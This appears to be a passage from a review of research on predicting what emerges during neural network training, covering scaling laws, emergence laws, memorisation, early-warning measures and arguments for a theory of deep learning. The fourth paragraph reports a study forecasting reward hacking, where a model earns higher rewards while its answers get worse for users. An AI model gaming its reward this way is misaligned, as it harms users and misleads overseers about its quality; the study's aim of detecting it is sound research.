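Some properties of training are already predictable in practice. Laboratories plan training runs using scaling laws, which predict a model's final loss from its size and the amount of computing power. Simon and colleagues count hyperparameter transfer, the reuse of a small model's settings under the maximal update parameterisation, among the practical successes of theory. Every new large model tests the prediction that these settings will still work well, but that prediction does not cover which circuits will form.

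Predicting a specific ability is harder, because its score may stay at chance until a model is good enough. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) use the fact that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. Suppose a task's score starts to rise at a pretraining loss of 2.6 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2.4 after 1,000 and at 2.2 after 100. If the trend continues, the score should start to rise at about 2.0 with ten examples. Snell and colleagues fit such a curve, called an emergence law, and extend it to models that see only a few examples in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, small models were enough to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That is useful for planning the next model, but much larger jumps are outside the tested range.

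Researchers can test predictions about memorisation more exactly, because they can name the text in advance. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to predict which sequences a large model would memorise. Partly trained checkpoints of the same model were better predictors than fully trained smaller models, but neither was good enough, and the problem remains open. The paper also describes researchers who hypothesised, before running their experiments, that models are more likely to memorise text they see later in training. The first tests found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one.

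Newer studies forecast failures during fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abahana and colleagues on reward hacking, in which a model gets higher rewards while its answers become worse for users. The study's predictor used signals such as the reward model's uncertainty and the diversity of the outputs. It would rank a random case of future reward hacking above a random case without it 82% of the time. Other studies use a model's internal activity to predict whether fine-tuning will make it misaligned.

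Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, including the progress measures for modular addition and the stages found with the local learning coefficient. If researchers track enough measures over enough checkpoints, at least one will almost always change shortly before an ability appears. To make a real forecast, they would need to fix the measure, the threshold and the expected outcome before the run, and also count false alarms in runs where the ability never appears.

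The equation that predicts the formation of induction heads from batch size and context size could be tested in this way. Nobody has yet demonstrated at scale a complete system that monitors a run, detects a problem and corrects the training.

### Whether theory can reach large models

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to the idea of a general theory of deep learning, including that researchers have tried for decades without success. They reply that many of the regularities a theory needs to explain have only recently emerged from large networks, that the field is now much bigger, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These points make the lack of a theory less discouraging, though they aren't evidence that one exists.

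A more serious objection is that current theories describe systems far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues agree that extending the theories to large models will take a long time. In the meantime, they expect "local theories" of particular parts of training to be useful, as hyperparameter transfer already is. That example supports their case for partial theories, but it doesn't show that the parts will eventually combine into an account of a language model's decisions.

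Other critics say that the field needs a theory of data, or that only a model's high-level behaviour matters. Simon and colleagues agree about the data, but argue that researchers also need to know how networks learn from it. They compare their approach to physics, the study of circuits to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and think all three are needed. The experiments on induction heads support the case for a theory of data, since how early the same architecture formed the heads depended on the training examples.

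Biderman and colleagues also argue that a science of AI must study training, but they are less committed to a mathematical theory derived from first principles. Three of the six authors also worked on the survey by Barez and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent assessments. Biderman and colleagues object to correcting a model's behaviour after training without asking why it developed. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the outputs more varied but did not remove the model's bias.

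One proposal is to judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property, then intervene before it develops, and finally design training to produce it. Researchers still can't design training for some goals that sound simple. For example, developers might want an image generator to show women in a profession at the rate found in official statistics. Matching that rate in the training images isn't enough, and no known training method reliably produces the desired result.

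Critics can object that engineering works well without such a science, or that networks are too complex and training too random to allow one. Biderman and colleagues answer that trial and error gives little warning of failures and little guidance at the next scale. They accept that theories may be approximate and limited to particular areas, and note that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes. The similar learning curves across random seeds support this answer for broad trends, but the disagreements on individual questions suggest a limit to what such a theory could predict.

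Both papers also consider whether AI systems will do this work instead of people. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to stay involved and argue that people need a theory they can understand if they are to oversee AI. Their forecast about experts could prove wrong, but people would still need explanations they can understand even if AI systems found the theory first. Biderman and colleagues warn that automated research could produce better models without explaining them. They apply the same standard to human researchers, because a curve fitted to past runs may predict a property correctly without explaining why training produces it.
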